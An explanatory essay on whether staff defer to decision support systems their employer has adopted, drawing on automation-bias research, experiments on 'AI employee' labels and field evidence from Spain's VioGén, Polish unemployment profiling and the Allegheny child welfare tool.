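# How institutional adoption of a decision support system shapes staff willingness to override it

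## What is an override, and where does a decision support system get its authority?

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, alert or recommendation but formally leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to warn nurses about patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, welfare agencies to rank families by risk, and insurers to suggest whether to pay a claim. Some systems use machine learning, while others use a short list of weighted questions. In every case, an employee must act on the output before it affects anyone, and the employer tells her that she may disagree with it.

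An override is a decision that departs from the system's output, made by someone entitled to make it. A clerk who retypes a claimant's details until the score drops has got round the output without overriding it. The EU's AI Act sets out this entitlement in its rule on human oversight, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act also distinguishes the developer that built a system from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act defines a deployer as a body using a system "under its authority". The law does not settle how much that authority influences the deployer's own staff.

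The usual measure of staff disagreement is the override rate, the share of outputs that staff depart from, and the acceptance rate is the remainder. If an agency's software produces 200 high scores in a month and staff depart from 16 of them, the override rate is 8 per cent and the acceptance rate is 92 per cent. An invented case shows why managers and vendors should be careful about reading a high acceptance rate as a sign of trust, as they like to do.

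### Three reasons for the same decision

A caseworker in a child protection agency receives a referral about a family whose neighbour has heard shouting. She visited the family five weeks ago, found the children well and the parents cooperative, and thinks the children are safe. The agency's software gives the family a score of 17 out of 20. Under agency guidance, staff should open an investigation at 15 or above unless the caseworker overrides the score and types in a reason. She opens an investigation.

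Perhaps she did so because she came to agree. She went back to the file because of the score, found two earlier referrals from another county, and changed her mind. She would now open the investigation even if the software broke down.

Or perhaps she supposed that a score built on thousands of cases was a better guide than one home visit, and accepted it without going back to the file. This is automation bias, in which people use a system's output instead of checking for themselves, and so miss its errors or act on them.

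Suppose instead that she went back, found nothing new, and worked out that the score was high because the family had used public clinics and housing aid for years, and each contact added points. She is still as sure as before that the children are safe. But her supervisor reviews every override, and if a child later came to harm, her typed reason would be the first thing anyone read, so she opens the investigation. Following an output one believes to be wrong is called compliance against judgement.

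The agency's database holds the same entry for all three caseworkers: score 17, investigation opened, no override. An acceptance rate of 92 per cent could consist of any mixture of these cases, and what the agency should do depends on the mixture. If a caseworker agreed with the score, she doesn't need to change what she does, but the agency still has to establish whether the score is accurate. If she accepted it because of automation bias, she needs time to check it, access to the evidence behind it, and perhaps a screen that asks for her view before showing the software's. None of this would help a caseworker who complied against her judgement, and a course on the limits of algorithms would teach her what she already knows. For her, the agency would have to change what happens after an override: who reviews it, whether it counts in her appraisal, and who takes the blame.

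Researchers can partly tell these apart by recording people's own judgement before showing them any output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, counts automation bias only when someone switches from their first answer to follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, similarly counts "negative consultations", in which a pathologist abandons a correct initial judgement for an erroneous output. Both designs exclude people who agreed with the advice from the start, but they cannot by themselves distinguish people who were persuaded by the advice from people who followed it while still thinking it wrong. That requires a further step, such as asking people privately what they believe after they have decided.

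Actual caseworkers will not divide so neatly. A caseworker who expects trouble for overriding the system has little reason to keep checking its output, since she would not act on what she found. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) suggest something similar in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, where they write that institutional incentives can foster uncritical thinking over time. Compliance may become a habit that looks like trust.

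### Automation bias and its opposite

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s and divided it into two errors. In *Automation*, she defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Investigating a safe family because of a mistaken score of 17 is a commission error. Overlooking a different family because it scored 4, and leaving a school nurse's note about bruises unread in the file, would be an omission error.

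Omission errors are hard to measure by counting overrides. Many systems only raise alerts. When such a system misses a case, it produces no output for staff to accept or override, so the override rate doesn't include the failure.

The word "bias" also implies that the person could have known better. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that someone who follows a wrong output with no contrary evidence available has made a mistake but is not biased, and the same can be true of an operator whose workload makes checking impossible. They divide automation bias into a weak form, in which the user does not look at the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which she looks, and may even reach her own view, but still gives the output more weight. A sceptic might answer that the strong form is often sensible, because a caseworker who is unsure of herself has reason to defer to software with a decent record.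 Their reply is that trust is miscalibrated whenever reliance goes beyond what the system's actual performance warrants, however unsure the user feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was built on data with too few gig workers but still defers to it when assessing one. The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to doubt the score, but weaker for a novice who has no such reason.

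The sceptic also finds it implausible that anyone confident an output is wrong would follow it anyway, and this point bears more directly on employers. Such behaviour does seem odd in a person with nothing at stake except being right, but it is easy to imagine in an employee. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves put such cases outside automation bias: a doctor who follows a prescription-monitoring tool because departing from it could get her flagged as an "overprescriber" is responding to an incentive, and may not trust the tool at all.

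The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It often develops after people see the algorithm make a mistake. If the caseworker always overrides the software after seeing it misjudge a family, and the 17 is right, a child stays in danger. The override rate alone therefore can't prove whether staff are judging independently or deferring unduly to the software.

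### What the designer supplies and what the employer supplies

Some of the weight that the 17 carries comes from the people who built the software, through its accuracy, its interface (such as a number in red, with or without an explanation) and the manual's claims about its performance. The rest comes from the agency, which selected the system, told staff to use it, set the threshold at 15, required a typed reason and assigned a supervisor to read those reasons. The agency can also discipline staff. Institutional authority is the weight an output carries because the employer chose the system, requires its use or monitors how it is used. If a friend ran the same software on a laptop and told the caseworker that the family came out at 17, she might be curious, but no threshold would apply and no supervisor would review her response.

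Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, group the influences on automation bias under the user, the technical design and the organisation. The organisational influences they list are guidance documents, procurement guidelines, audits, incentive programmes and informal norms. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, borrow the political economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and may never see in writing. They apply it to hospitals, where oversight is usually shared across a team, and seniority, professional discipline and legal liability all affect who questions whom.

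The law does not yet fully address this. The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but it makes the provider, its term for the developer, responsible for helping those people stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that some causes of the bias are organisational and therefore outside the provider's control. Staff have even less control. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) observe that employees usually remain responsible for the decisions but have no say in whether or how their employer introduces the system.

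### The right to decide and control over the decision

Two terms from economics describe the caseworker's position. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. They show how one person can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

In their model a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. By spending effort, the boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*; the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed boss does best to accept the informed subordinate's favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

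*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of finding out. The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. She goes on investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, and what it brings in is *B*(1 − *αe*). A better informed and more like-minded subordinate therefore makes it less worth her while to check.

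If the caseworker takes the boss's role and the software the subordinate's, her right to override is formal authority. When the queue of referrals leaves her four minutes a family, it is harder for her to find out about each case herself, so *E* falls and real authority passes to the score without anyone ordering her to defer. An accurate score has the same effect. Time pressure is a rival explanation for much of what looks like institutional pressure, because an overworked caseworker would also approve a colleague's memo without checking it.

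The model fits imperfectly in two places. Software has no interests, so any gap that *α* measures must lie between the caseworker and whoever configured the system; an agency may prefer fifty needless investigations to one publicized child death. More importantly, the boss in the model can overrule without penalty once she is informed, whereas the caseworker has a boss of her own. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's older definition, on which authority exists when a worker lets the boss choose her actions within some "area of acceptance". For most people, that area easily includes an instruction to use a risk score. If the model includes a penalty for overruling, an informed caseworker will follow an output she knows to be wrong whenever the penalty outweighs what she would gain by being right. More time or better information would not prevent this compliance against judgement.

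### Adoption as a display of responsibility

Sociology offers one explanation for why an employer would penalise staff for departing from a tool that is only meant to help. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt many procedures, departments and techniques because society regards them as marks of a properly run organisation, regardless of their effect on the work. Data processing and personnel selection are among their examples. They write that using such techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence." They also mention econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes, but that reassure investors beforehand and let managers show they followed a prudent procedure if the plan fails.

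A risk score can serve a child protection agency in the same way. A caseworker who follows the score shares the agency's ready-made justification, while one who departs from it has to supply her own. This extends Meyer and Rowan's argument, since they were writing mainly about how organisations secure their standing and said little about individual employees. But they also argue that organisations that adopt something for show tend to keep it separate from daily work and avoid inspecting too closely. Such an agency would buy the software, announce it, and leave its caseworkers to carry on as before. The theory therefore predicts deference only where somebody monitors how staff use the score.

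### The claim and what would test it

The claim to test is that staff find the same output harder to challenge once their employer has adopted the system. Adoption may make them less likely to doubt the output, or less willing to act on their doubts. Doubting the output less can be reasonable if the employer tested the system before buying it, because staff then have some evidence that it works.

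The clearest support for the claim would come from experiments that hold the system's output fixed and vary only the institution's backing. The claim would be supported if people check less when the institution backs the system, or depart less from outputs they privately think are wrong. Outside the laboratory, supporting evidence would include override rates that fall when managers start reviewing overrides while the software stays the same, and staff who report following outputs they disbelieved and name their employer as the reason. Kahn and colleagues offer a rougher comparison of this type. The US Army and Navy run similar air defence systems, but Army guidance and training favoured the automatic mode, while the Navy's favoured human decisions. The two services differ in many other ways, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of the claim than as proof.

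The claim would be weaker if experiments found that institutional backing makes no difference, or that it makes people more suspicious because they distrust management. It would also be weaker if staff freely overrode systems that their employer chose and required them to use. If deference depended on the output's accuracy and the time available for checking, regardless of who chose the system, adoption would explain little of it.

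## Does an institution's backing make people check a system less?

Emma Wiles, a Boston University professor who studies how AI affects workers, and three co-authors from Boston Consulting Group ran an experiment close to the one needed to test this claim. They gave managers identical documents and varied what they said about the author. Some firms now list AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on the organisational chart with a name and a job description. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call such an agent an "AI employee" and note that it often runs on the same technology as an agent that staff operate themselves. The difference is the formal role the employer has given it. These agents draft documents instead of scoring cases, so they are decision support systems only in a loose sense, but a human manager still has to check the draft and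 sign it off.

### The same errors under three labels

The team surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation already had AI agents on its chart. About a week later, the researchers invited them all to an experiment. After excluding those who failed an attention check, they had 813 participants. Each had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents with planted errors: job descriptions for the HR managers and budgets for the finance managers. The researchers told a random third of the participants that the drafts had been produced with an AI tool, another third that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the author was Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

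Over the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to how well managers checked the work, whether they asked for a second review, or whom they held responsible. But Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) that, among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their org charts, those who thought ALEX-3 had produced the work checked it 16% less intensively than those who thought a tool had.

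Journalists have sometimes reported this finding imprecisely. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reports an 18% fall and writes as though it applied to managers in general. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about what appears to be a later version of the paper, reports a 17% fall and applies it only to the subgroup.

Strictly, the 16% isn't a count of missed errors either. It is a fall in the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*), the share of a manager's corrections that pick out real errors, with recall (*R*), the share of the real errors that she finds:

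*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager marks ten passages and is right about eight. Her precision is 0.8, her recall is 0.4, and her F1 score is about 0.53. At the firms with AI agents on their charts, the average F1 score was 0.44 when the AI was labeled a tool and about 0.07 lower when it was labeled an employee. Precision and recall both fell, so these managers found fewer of the errors, and a larger share of the passages they marked were not errors.

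The same managers also asked for a second reviewer more often. Almost everyone in the study asked when the request was free, so the researchers paid managers for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors and charged them if they had found most. At the charting firms, half of the managers who thought a tool had written the drafts still asked, and the share was 22 percentage points higher among those who thought ALEX-3 had written them. The average participant found only about four errors in ten, so asking was usually the sensible choice.

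Finally, the researchers asked participants to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents. At the charting firms, managers with the AI employee gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI system about 8 more. Krass quotes a manager whose firm has an agent named Kevin. The manager said that when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

### Trust in the employer, or somebody else's job

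Wiles has given two explanations of this in interviews. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article in the human resources press, managers tend to assume that their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee. That would be a clear case of institutional authority, because managers would be relying on their employer's choice of system instead of checking its work. In The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles speculates instead that managers did not feel responsible for the errors because they could blame the technical team or the executives who had wanted AI employees.

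The data fit the second explanation better. Managers' confidence about signing off ALEX-3's documents did not measurably rise, and their requests for another reviewer went up. If they had trusted the system because their employer had vetted it, they should have been more confident and asked for fewer reviews. Wiles made the same point to HCAMag: "It's not that they necessarily think it's so good". The split of responsibility doesn't fit, however. Managers who were thinking of the executives behind the project might have given the firm's leaders a larger share, but they did not, and the points went mostly to the software.

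This suggests that staff might accept a score for some reason other than agreeing with it, trusting it, or complying against their own judgement because they fear the consequences of an override. A child protection caseworker might accept a score of 17 because she thinks checking it is the job of whoever brought in the software. In that case, her employer would need to make clear that the job is hers. Her failure to check also fits the older finding that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision.

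Whether passing the work on does harm depends on the second reviewer. If that person reads carefully, the firm pays for two reviews and catches the errors. But as Heil notes, the researchers did not observe any later review, and in a real firm the next reader would also see ALEX-3's name on the document.

### How far the result reaches

Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, they can attribute the difference between managers within the charting firms to the label. They could not assign managers to firms, however, so it is unknown whether putting an AI agent on a firm's chart would make its managers review less carefully. Managers at charting firms were more likely to work for companies with more than 10,000 staff (31%, against 17% elsewhere) and to have a direct manager who encouraged them to use AI (71%, against 53%). They also held lower positions on average, and junior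 managers may be readier to send a document to their superiors whatever its source. Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern when they split the sample by AI use, industry or company size. That makes the chart a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out every other difference in how these firms work.

The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the 813 participants came from charting firms, it had roughly 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. Heil adds that this split was not the main one registered before data collection. A subgroup result that follows an overall null result deserves some suspicion, since researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance. But the researchers had a reason to expect this difference. They cite Meyer and Rowan's theory that formal structures confer legitimacy, and argue that "AI employee" is empty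 talk to a manager whose firm has no such thing. The results for checking and for requests are reasonably firm by the usual statistical standards, but the difference between charting and other firms in how managers divided responsibility meets only a lenient standard.

Then there is the wording of the labels, which changed more than a name. In the tool version, the manager had recently started using the tool and had produced the drafts with it herself. In the AI employee version, ALEX-3 had joined her team six months earlier, appeared on the department's chart and had written the drafts for her. A manager might check less because the work was not her own, or because six months without a disaster is mildly reassuring. The human label helps here. Alex had also spent six months on the team and also appeared on the chart, yet managers did not check Alex's work any less than the tool's. Delegation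 and time served therefore cannot explain the drop by themselves. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers also described Alex as a recent hire, which may have invited closer reading.)

The experiment gives limited support to the claim. It suggests that an employer can weaken checking by giving software an official position, at least among people whose workplace already has such positions. It doesn't show whether people follow a system against their own judgement, because managers who missed an error had no reason to object.

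### When colleagues vouch for a system

An employer can also make a system more credible through its choice of who helps build it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues studied this at Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, where staff called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown's article for MIT's business school, describes the study. For half of their decisions, allocators received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and whose workings they could not follow. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

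The allocators accepted more of the opaque model's advice, which surprised people who had assumed that explanations build trust. Interviews with the allocators explained the result. When the simple model produced an odd number, they could see how it had got there, so they made up a story about what it had missed and overruled it. This was often a mistake. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The allocators couldn't see how the opaque model reached its numbers, but they knew that their peers had helped to develop and test it. The researchers attribute the greater acceptance to the combination of these two factors, and call the second "social proof", the habit of taking guidance from other people's behaviour when unsure.

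The comparison between the models doesn't show how much the peers contributed, because the models also differed in complexity and in the data they used. A better test would use one opaque model and tell only half of the allocators that colleagues had worked on it. Even that would measure the effect of backing from colleagues, not from management. Staff may have good reason to treat the two differently, since an allocator who helped to test a model knows what goes wrong in the shops and an executive who signed the contract may not.

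Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes compared the influence of bosses and colleagues, though only in an imagined workplace. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), they asked people in the UK to imagine being a new analyst at a consulting firm who can get help from a senior analyst or from an AI tool. Some participants read about what their colleagues usually do, and others about what their superior usually does. Participants were then told which kind of help they had chosen and that the client disliked the report, and the researchers measured how much they regretted the choice.

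Participants regretted a choice more when it went against the local norm. They also regretted choosing the AI tool more than choosing the human, but this gap narrowed when using AI was the norm. The researchers expected participants to regret breaking with a superior's example more than breaking with colleagues', since a superior can punish, but found no significant difference.

This result is limited evidence about whether staff will override a system. The participants made no choices, had no document to check and faced no actual superior, and regret after a failure is different from a decision to override. The superior in the story also used the AI tool without recommending it. Social scientists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what people do, from an injunctive norm, which is what they approve of. An agency that requires its caseworkers to consult a risk score sets an injunctive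 norm with a penalty attached, and the vignette included no comparable requirement or penalty.

Still, the study offers a reason why someone might follow a doubtful output once everyone around her does so. If the output proves wrong, following it was still the normal thing to do. Kornowicz and colleagues also cite similar earlier work. Alexander and colleagues found in 2018 that seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Bogard and Shu found in 2022 that people's aversion to algorithms could reverse when the norm favoured using one.

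### What happens when the employer insists

An online education company in China gave its sales staff an AI tool that suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class. The staff used it for only about 20% of prospective students, and tended to save it for the ones they thought least likely to sign up. The company had chosen and paid for the tool, but this did not make the staff defer to it.

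CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes a field experiment that Cao Xinyu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and three colleagues then ran with 171 of the sales staff. For three weeks, one group had to use the tool, another could not use it, and the third could choose. The tool converted students into customers about as well as the staff did, with less effort. After the three weeks, the staff who had been required to use the tool continued to use it more than the control group did. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, by one of the researchers, reports that the increase was almost 16% and did not fade over time.

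The researchers think management's order worked by giving sceptical staff evidence about the tool that they had been avoiding, rather than by making them deferential. Staff whose conversion rates had risen most during the compulsory weeks used the tool most afterwards, and used it more for their best prospects. Habit or simple obedience would have affected everyone in the group in much the same way, whatever their results.

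That is probably right for the group, but it is less reassuring about individuals. If the tool was on average no better than the staff at winning customers, a salesperson whose sales jumped in those three weeks may have been lucky, and her new confidence in the tool would rest partly on that luck. The experiment measured how often staff used the tool, not whether they noticed when it suggested an unsuitable teacher. More use could mean better-informed trust, less checking, or both.

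The company's staff also had an advantage over caseworkers because they soon found out whether a student had signed up. A caseworker who investigates a safe family because of a high score may never learn that the investigation was needless. Being forced to use the score for three weeks would give her practice in following it but very little evidence about whether it was right. Cao warns that resistance may increase if employees feel pressured without a clear context.

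### A score with nobody's authority behind it

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to software merely because it is software, and did not find that they do. If they did, the employer's backing would hardly matter. For *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), they asked 605 Dutch citizens to act as members of a school board that had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. The role was realistic because volunteers without professional training can sit on such boards in the Netherlands.

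Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants had. All participants read that the scores were 95% accurate. The researchers made the scores conflict with the evaluations by never giving the worst evaluation to the teacher with the lowest score, a 4. In some versions, that teacher had the best evaluation.

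Among participants who thought the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those who thought it came from human experts. Roughly four out of five people in each group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The study could have missed a modest effect, since so few people in either group followed the score. If we take the experts' 11.9% as the baseline, the true figure for the algorithm could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 18%. Even at 18%, a large majority would have overridden a score they had just read was 95% accurate.

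Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count automation bias only when people follow an algorithm more readily than they follow a human expert who gives the same advice. The usual meaning is broader and would include a participant who accepted the algorithm's score without reading the written evaluation. If just as many people did this with the consultants' score, the comparison would not detect it. This matters less because so few people followed the score at all.

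A second study, with 904 citizens, again found no automation bias. It also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score now had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani. Participants of Dutch descent were more inclined to follow the score when it counted against her, and whether the score came from an algorithm or from human experts made no significant difference.

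The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and officials discriminated against minorities as a result. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the change from citizens to officials could also explain the difference. If the researchers are right, an institution's record with one system may affect how much its staff trust the next, and staff might give little weight to its endorsement soon after a public scandal.

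These studies count against the idea that people give a number special weight because it comes from a computer. They are weaker evidence about the effect of an employer's backing. The score in the experiment came from an outside body with the invented name of "Innovative Teachers' Evaluation", and no headteacher had told the board to use it. The written evaluation came from a human resources officer of the educational association that ran the school, so participants who overrode the score were siding with the institution's own officer. The result might be quite different if the officer had provided the same score and instructed the board to normally follow it.

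### The endorsement itself

Of these researchers, only Cao and her colleagues varied what a real employer required of its own staff, and they measured sales and use of the tool. Wiles and colleagues measured checking, but with an imaginary AI employee on an imaginary chart. None of them told only half of a workforce that management had tested and endorsed a system, gave everyone the same outputs, and counted the errors each half let through. None asked staff privately whether they believed the outputs they had accepted, or put staff under a manager who could penalise them for objecting.

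In *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations*, a field experiment registered with the American Economic Association, Chen (2026) plans to use daily records from individual ponds to study what workers do when an AI system's recommendations conflict with their managers' directives. The AI's advice might make workers more obedient to their managers, or it might give them an excuse not to follow the directives.

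## How often do staff override the systems they are given?

Experiments with imaginary employers do not show what staff do when the employer, the software and the consequences are real, but agencies' records give part of the answer. Spanish police keep the score that their software produces in about 95% of domestic violence cases. Polish job counsellors changed fewer than one in 100 of the profiles that a government system assigned to unemployed people. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supervisors at one point overrode about a quarter of the cases in which a child welfare tool called for an investigation. These figures count different things, so they do not show which staff were the most deferential.

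### VioGén in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner or former partner, a police officer questions her and enters the answers into a program called VioGén, which estimates the risk that he will attack her again. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In the March 2019 version of the form, the officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent. The program adds up their weights and converts the total into one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which the auditing group Eticas carried out without access to the code, reports that the designers of an earlier version set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection.

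Police protection depends on the risk level. A woman at negligible or low risk mostly gets follow-up calls, while one at extreme risk may have police guarding her around the clock. An officer who disagrees with the level can raise it but not lower it.

Eticas traces the 95% to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (AlgorithmWatch, 2020) also attributes it to a study from that year. In a 2024 New York Times report, republished by The Star, officials said that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. Officers may still have been accepting scores at the same rate a decade later, or the officials may have been quoting the old figure. The difference matters because the ministry had since changed the form. AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled with the 2019 version, so officers who still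 accepted 95% of the scores would have been accepting quite different ones. The 2014 study may also not have been independent of the system. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book about VioGén by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator, and López Ossorio helped to create the program.

The New York Times also examined judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 that gave the scores of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had put 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The ministry objected that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. In 2024, 83% of active cases were at these lower levels, and the share had been higher in earlier years. If the score had no bearing on who would be killed, about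 81 of the 98 women should have been at those levels. This rough comparison suggests that the program identifies some of the women in most danger but misses many others.

An officer could have raised the risk level for any of those 55 women, but the officers may not have doubted the scores. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their apartment outside Madrid. VioGén put her at low risk, the police accepted the result, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them. An officer who has not heard the neighbours' account has little evidence against a low score and may sincerely agree with it.

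Lack of time is part of the explanation. A police union says that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and Eticas cites a report that officers relied more heavily on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. The institution's backing may also play a part. In 2024, former partners killed three women within 24 hours, including one whom VioGén had put at low risk. The interior minister said afterwards that he still had "absolute confidence" in the system. A junior officer might hesitate to contradict a program that the minister defends. But the 95% figure was already ten years old by then, and it does not show why officers left the scores alone.

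An officer's decision about whether to override a score can affect what other people do. In 2016, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. When Hemid's brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police would do nothing because her score was low. An officer who lets a doubtful score stand may expect a judge to catch any mistake, while the judge treats the score as the considered view of the police.

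### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance" from 27 May 2014 to 15 June 2019 (Flaszyńska, 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*). The software based each profile on the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. People in profile I, whom the system rated as most employable, could get a limited range of help, and those in profile II could apply for the widest range. Profile III, which covered about a third of the unemployed, offered almost nothing in practice. The unemployed person could not appeal, but the counsellor could assign a different profile.

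Counsellors rarely overrode the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite early ministry statistics showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles and that 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. The share of profiles changed was still below 4% later.

These two figures are more consistent than they seem. In 2014 there was one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people on average. If each counsellor had profiled that many people once, 0.58% would come to between one and two changes per counsellor. About half of the counsellors evidently knew how to change a profile and had been willing to do it at least once, so the low rate cannot be due only to ignorance of the option. The figures also show why the share of cases changed and the share of staff who made changes need to be counted separately. Eticas at one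 point writes that 95% of Spanish police officers left the score unchanged, when the figure refers to 95% of cases. A similar mistake with the Polish figures would suggest that almost no counsellors had overridden the system, when about half had.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give several reasons for the counsellors' reluctance. To change a profile, a counsellor had to spend time typing a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In one short-staffed office, counsellors saw 60 to 70 people a day. In AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned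 a decision.

Time pressure and fear would affect different stages of the decision. A counsellor with five minutes may never discover that the profile is wrong, whereas one who fears her supervisor may discover it and leave it unchanged. Both probably happened. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that staff were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. This is better evidence than the override rate that staff complied against their own judgement, because it includes what they thought. But staff can criticise a system in general without believing that it has misjudged a particular client.

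In a 2016 ministry survey, 44.6% of the 327 job centres that replied said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Flaszyńska reports that 87.8% of the centres complained about the kinds of help that each profile allowed. A counsellor could agree that a chronically ill man belonged in profile III and still object that this left her almost nothing to offer him. The survey therefore cannot show how many individual results counsellors thought were mistaken.

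Some counsellors who disagreed with the software found ways around it. They chose how to phrase the questions and which listed answer came closest to what the person had said, so they could influence the result before the software calculated it. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded "too much competition" when she thought the real problem was the lack of an address. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. The 2022 study calls such practices "invisible" because staff worked around the system without openly correcting it. When a counsellor changes the answers instead of the profile, the ministry's statistics count the output as accepted. Staff can therefore be more independent than the override rate suggests, although this does not necessarily benefit the people being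 profiled.

Offices also differed in how much weight they gave the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. Every office had the same questionnaire and formula, so this is some of the most useful evidence for the employer's influence as distinct from the designer's. Niklas attributes the variation to local organisational culture, but he doesn't give override rates for individual offices, which also differed in staffing. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) also finds that the Polish staff's oversight depended on their circumstances as well as on the limits of human attention. She groups the influences under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

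Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of the profiling rules in 2018, and a law passed in 2019 abolished the profiles. But the ministry kept a revised questionnaire in the software as an optional aid and left the scoring formula unchanged. Comparing how counsellors treated the results before and after 2019 would come close to isolating the effect of the ministry's requirement, although counsellors also had less reason to dispute a result that no longer limited what help people could receive.

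### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since 2016, child welfare staff in Allegheny County have used a tool that scores many of the calls they receive about possible abuse or neglect on a scale of 1 to 20. It uses the county's administrative records to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. A call screener considers the score along with the details of the report, and the county then investigates or dismisses the call. In an April 2024 research summary, the county's Department of Human Services describes the tool as still in use, in an office that makes more than 80 such decisions a day.

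For some high and low scores, the county's software sets a default decision instead of only advising the screener. If the score is between 18 and 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the default is "investigate". If the score is between 1 and 12 and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" sets the default to "dismiss". Supervisors may override either default. The county writes that they "do so regularly" but gives no current rate.

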